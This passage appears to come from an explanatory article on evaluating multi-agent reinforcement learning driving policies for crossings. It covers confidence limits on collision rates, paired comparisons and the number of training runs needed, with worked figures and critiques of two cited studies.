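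Pairing can greatly reduce the computing needed to compare two methods. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 across episodes, a paired comparison needs only a fifth as many episodes as an unpaired one for the same precision.

Reported results should include the loss rate on each type of link, the distribution of burst lengths, and the range together with its PRR threshold. They should also include the age of the messages when the policy used them, including the oldest 1 percent. For each collision, the age of the last record from the other car helps show whether communication was to blame.

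### How many episodes are enough?

A run without collisions proves less than it seems to. If the probability of a collision is p per episode, the chance of 50 collision-free episodes is (1 − p)^50. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

A policy that crashes in 5.8 percent of episodes still has a 1 in 20 chance of completing 50 episodes without a collision. If a policy has no collisions in 50 test episodes, the 95 percent upper limit on its crash rate is therefore 5.8 percent. For larger numbers of collision-free episodes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes.

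| Episodes without a collision | Upper limit on collision probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent |

Even a collision rate of 0.1 percent per crossing would be far too high on the road, because a car that crossed ten such junctions a day would collide about once every 100 days.

Small differences between policies are just as uncertain. The RSR-RSMARL tests had 50 episodes per version, and some versions had no collisions while others had two. If two equally safe versions have two collisions between them in 100 episodes, both collisions will be in the same version's episodes about half the time. With 50 unpaired episodes per version, the difference between a version with no collisions and another version is statistically significant only if the other has at least six. Reliably distinguishing a collision rate of 1 percent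 from 2 percent takes about 2,300 episodes per policy.

Researchers can use their computing time better by starting episodes in dangerous situations, for example with two cars on conflicting paths and an outage already under way. Suppose such situations occur in one of every 1,000 real crossings. If 3,000 of these episodes pass without a collision, the situations contribute at most about one collision per million crossings. This estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-1,000 figure, which has to come from road data.

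More episodes can't make up for too few training runs, because they only measure the same trained network more precisely.

Schaffenroth and colleagues trained ten pairs of networks, which is a good design. They tested each pair in 32 settings and treated the 320 differences as independent, which gave a p-value of 0.0126. But a network that trained well will tend to do well in many settings, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Averaging the 32 differences within each pair and comparing the ten averages would be safer.

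With ten pairs, even a simple count of wins can be convincing. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win at least nine pairs only about 2 percent of the time. With three training runs per method, as Xu and colleagues used for DCT-MARL, one method would win all three pairs by chance a quarter of the time.
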